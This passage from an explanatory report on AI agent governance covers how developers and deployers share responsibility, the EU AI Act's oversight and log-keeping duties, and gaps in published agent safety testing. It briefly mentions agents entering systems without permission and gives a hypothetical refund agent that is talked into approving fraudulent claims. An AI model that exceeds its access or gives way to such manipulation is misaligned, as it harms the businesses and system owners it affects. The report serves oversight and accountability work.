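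Developers have sometimes acted quickly. After the incidents they disclosed in July, OpenAI and Anthropic both began notifying victims within days of finding out. But the companies chose to do this, and system owners need to know how quickly a developer will tell them if its agent gets in without their permission.

### The developer's part and the deployer's part

When a business deploys an agent, the model's provider and the business each control things the other can't. The provider trains the model, chooses its safeguards and decides when to update it. The business chooses the task, connects the agent to its data, grants permissions and decides who approves what. A third company may supply the harness or a connector.

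Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund agent updates the model, and the new version more readily accepts claims that a box arrived empty. The supplier doesn't know that the shop's daily cap is $15,000, and the shop may not know about the update. If thieves take $3,000 a day for a week, each can reasonably blame the other. A contract could prevent much of this by requiring the supplier to announce updates in advance and the shop to repeat its tests before accepting them. It should also specify who investigates an incident and who may see the logs, because each will hold part of the evidence.

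The EU AI Act divides duties in a similar way for high-risk systems. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and retain the logs it controls for at least six months.

If a business uses a general-purpose agent that wasn't sold for a high-risk use to screen job applicants, it can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties, even though it may not know how the model was trained. The business therefore has a strong reason to ask the developer for safety evidence before changing the agent's purpose.

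Evidence of safety testing is often hard to find. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

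The index measures disclosure, so a developer with a blank entry may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. It also describes agents at the end of 2025, before the year's incidents and the new evaluation agreements. But those agreements involve only a few of the largest developers, and a business may buy its agent from a smaller company that builds on one of their models. Even a good assessment of the model wouldn't cover that company's harness, tools or default permissions. The business would have to ask the company for its test results or test the agent itself.
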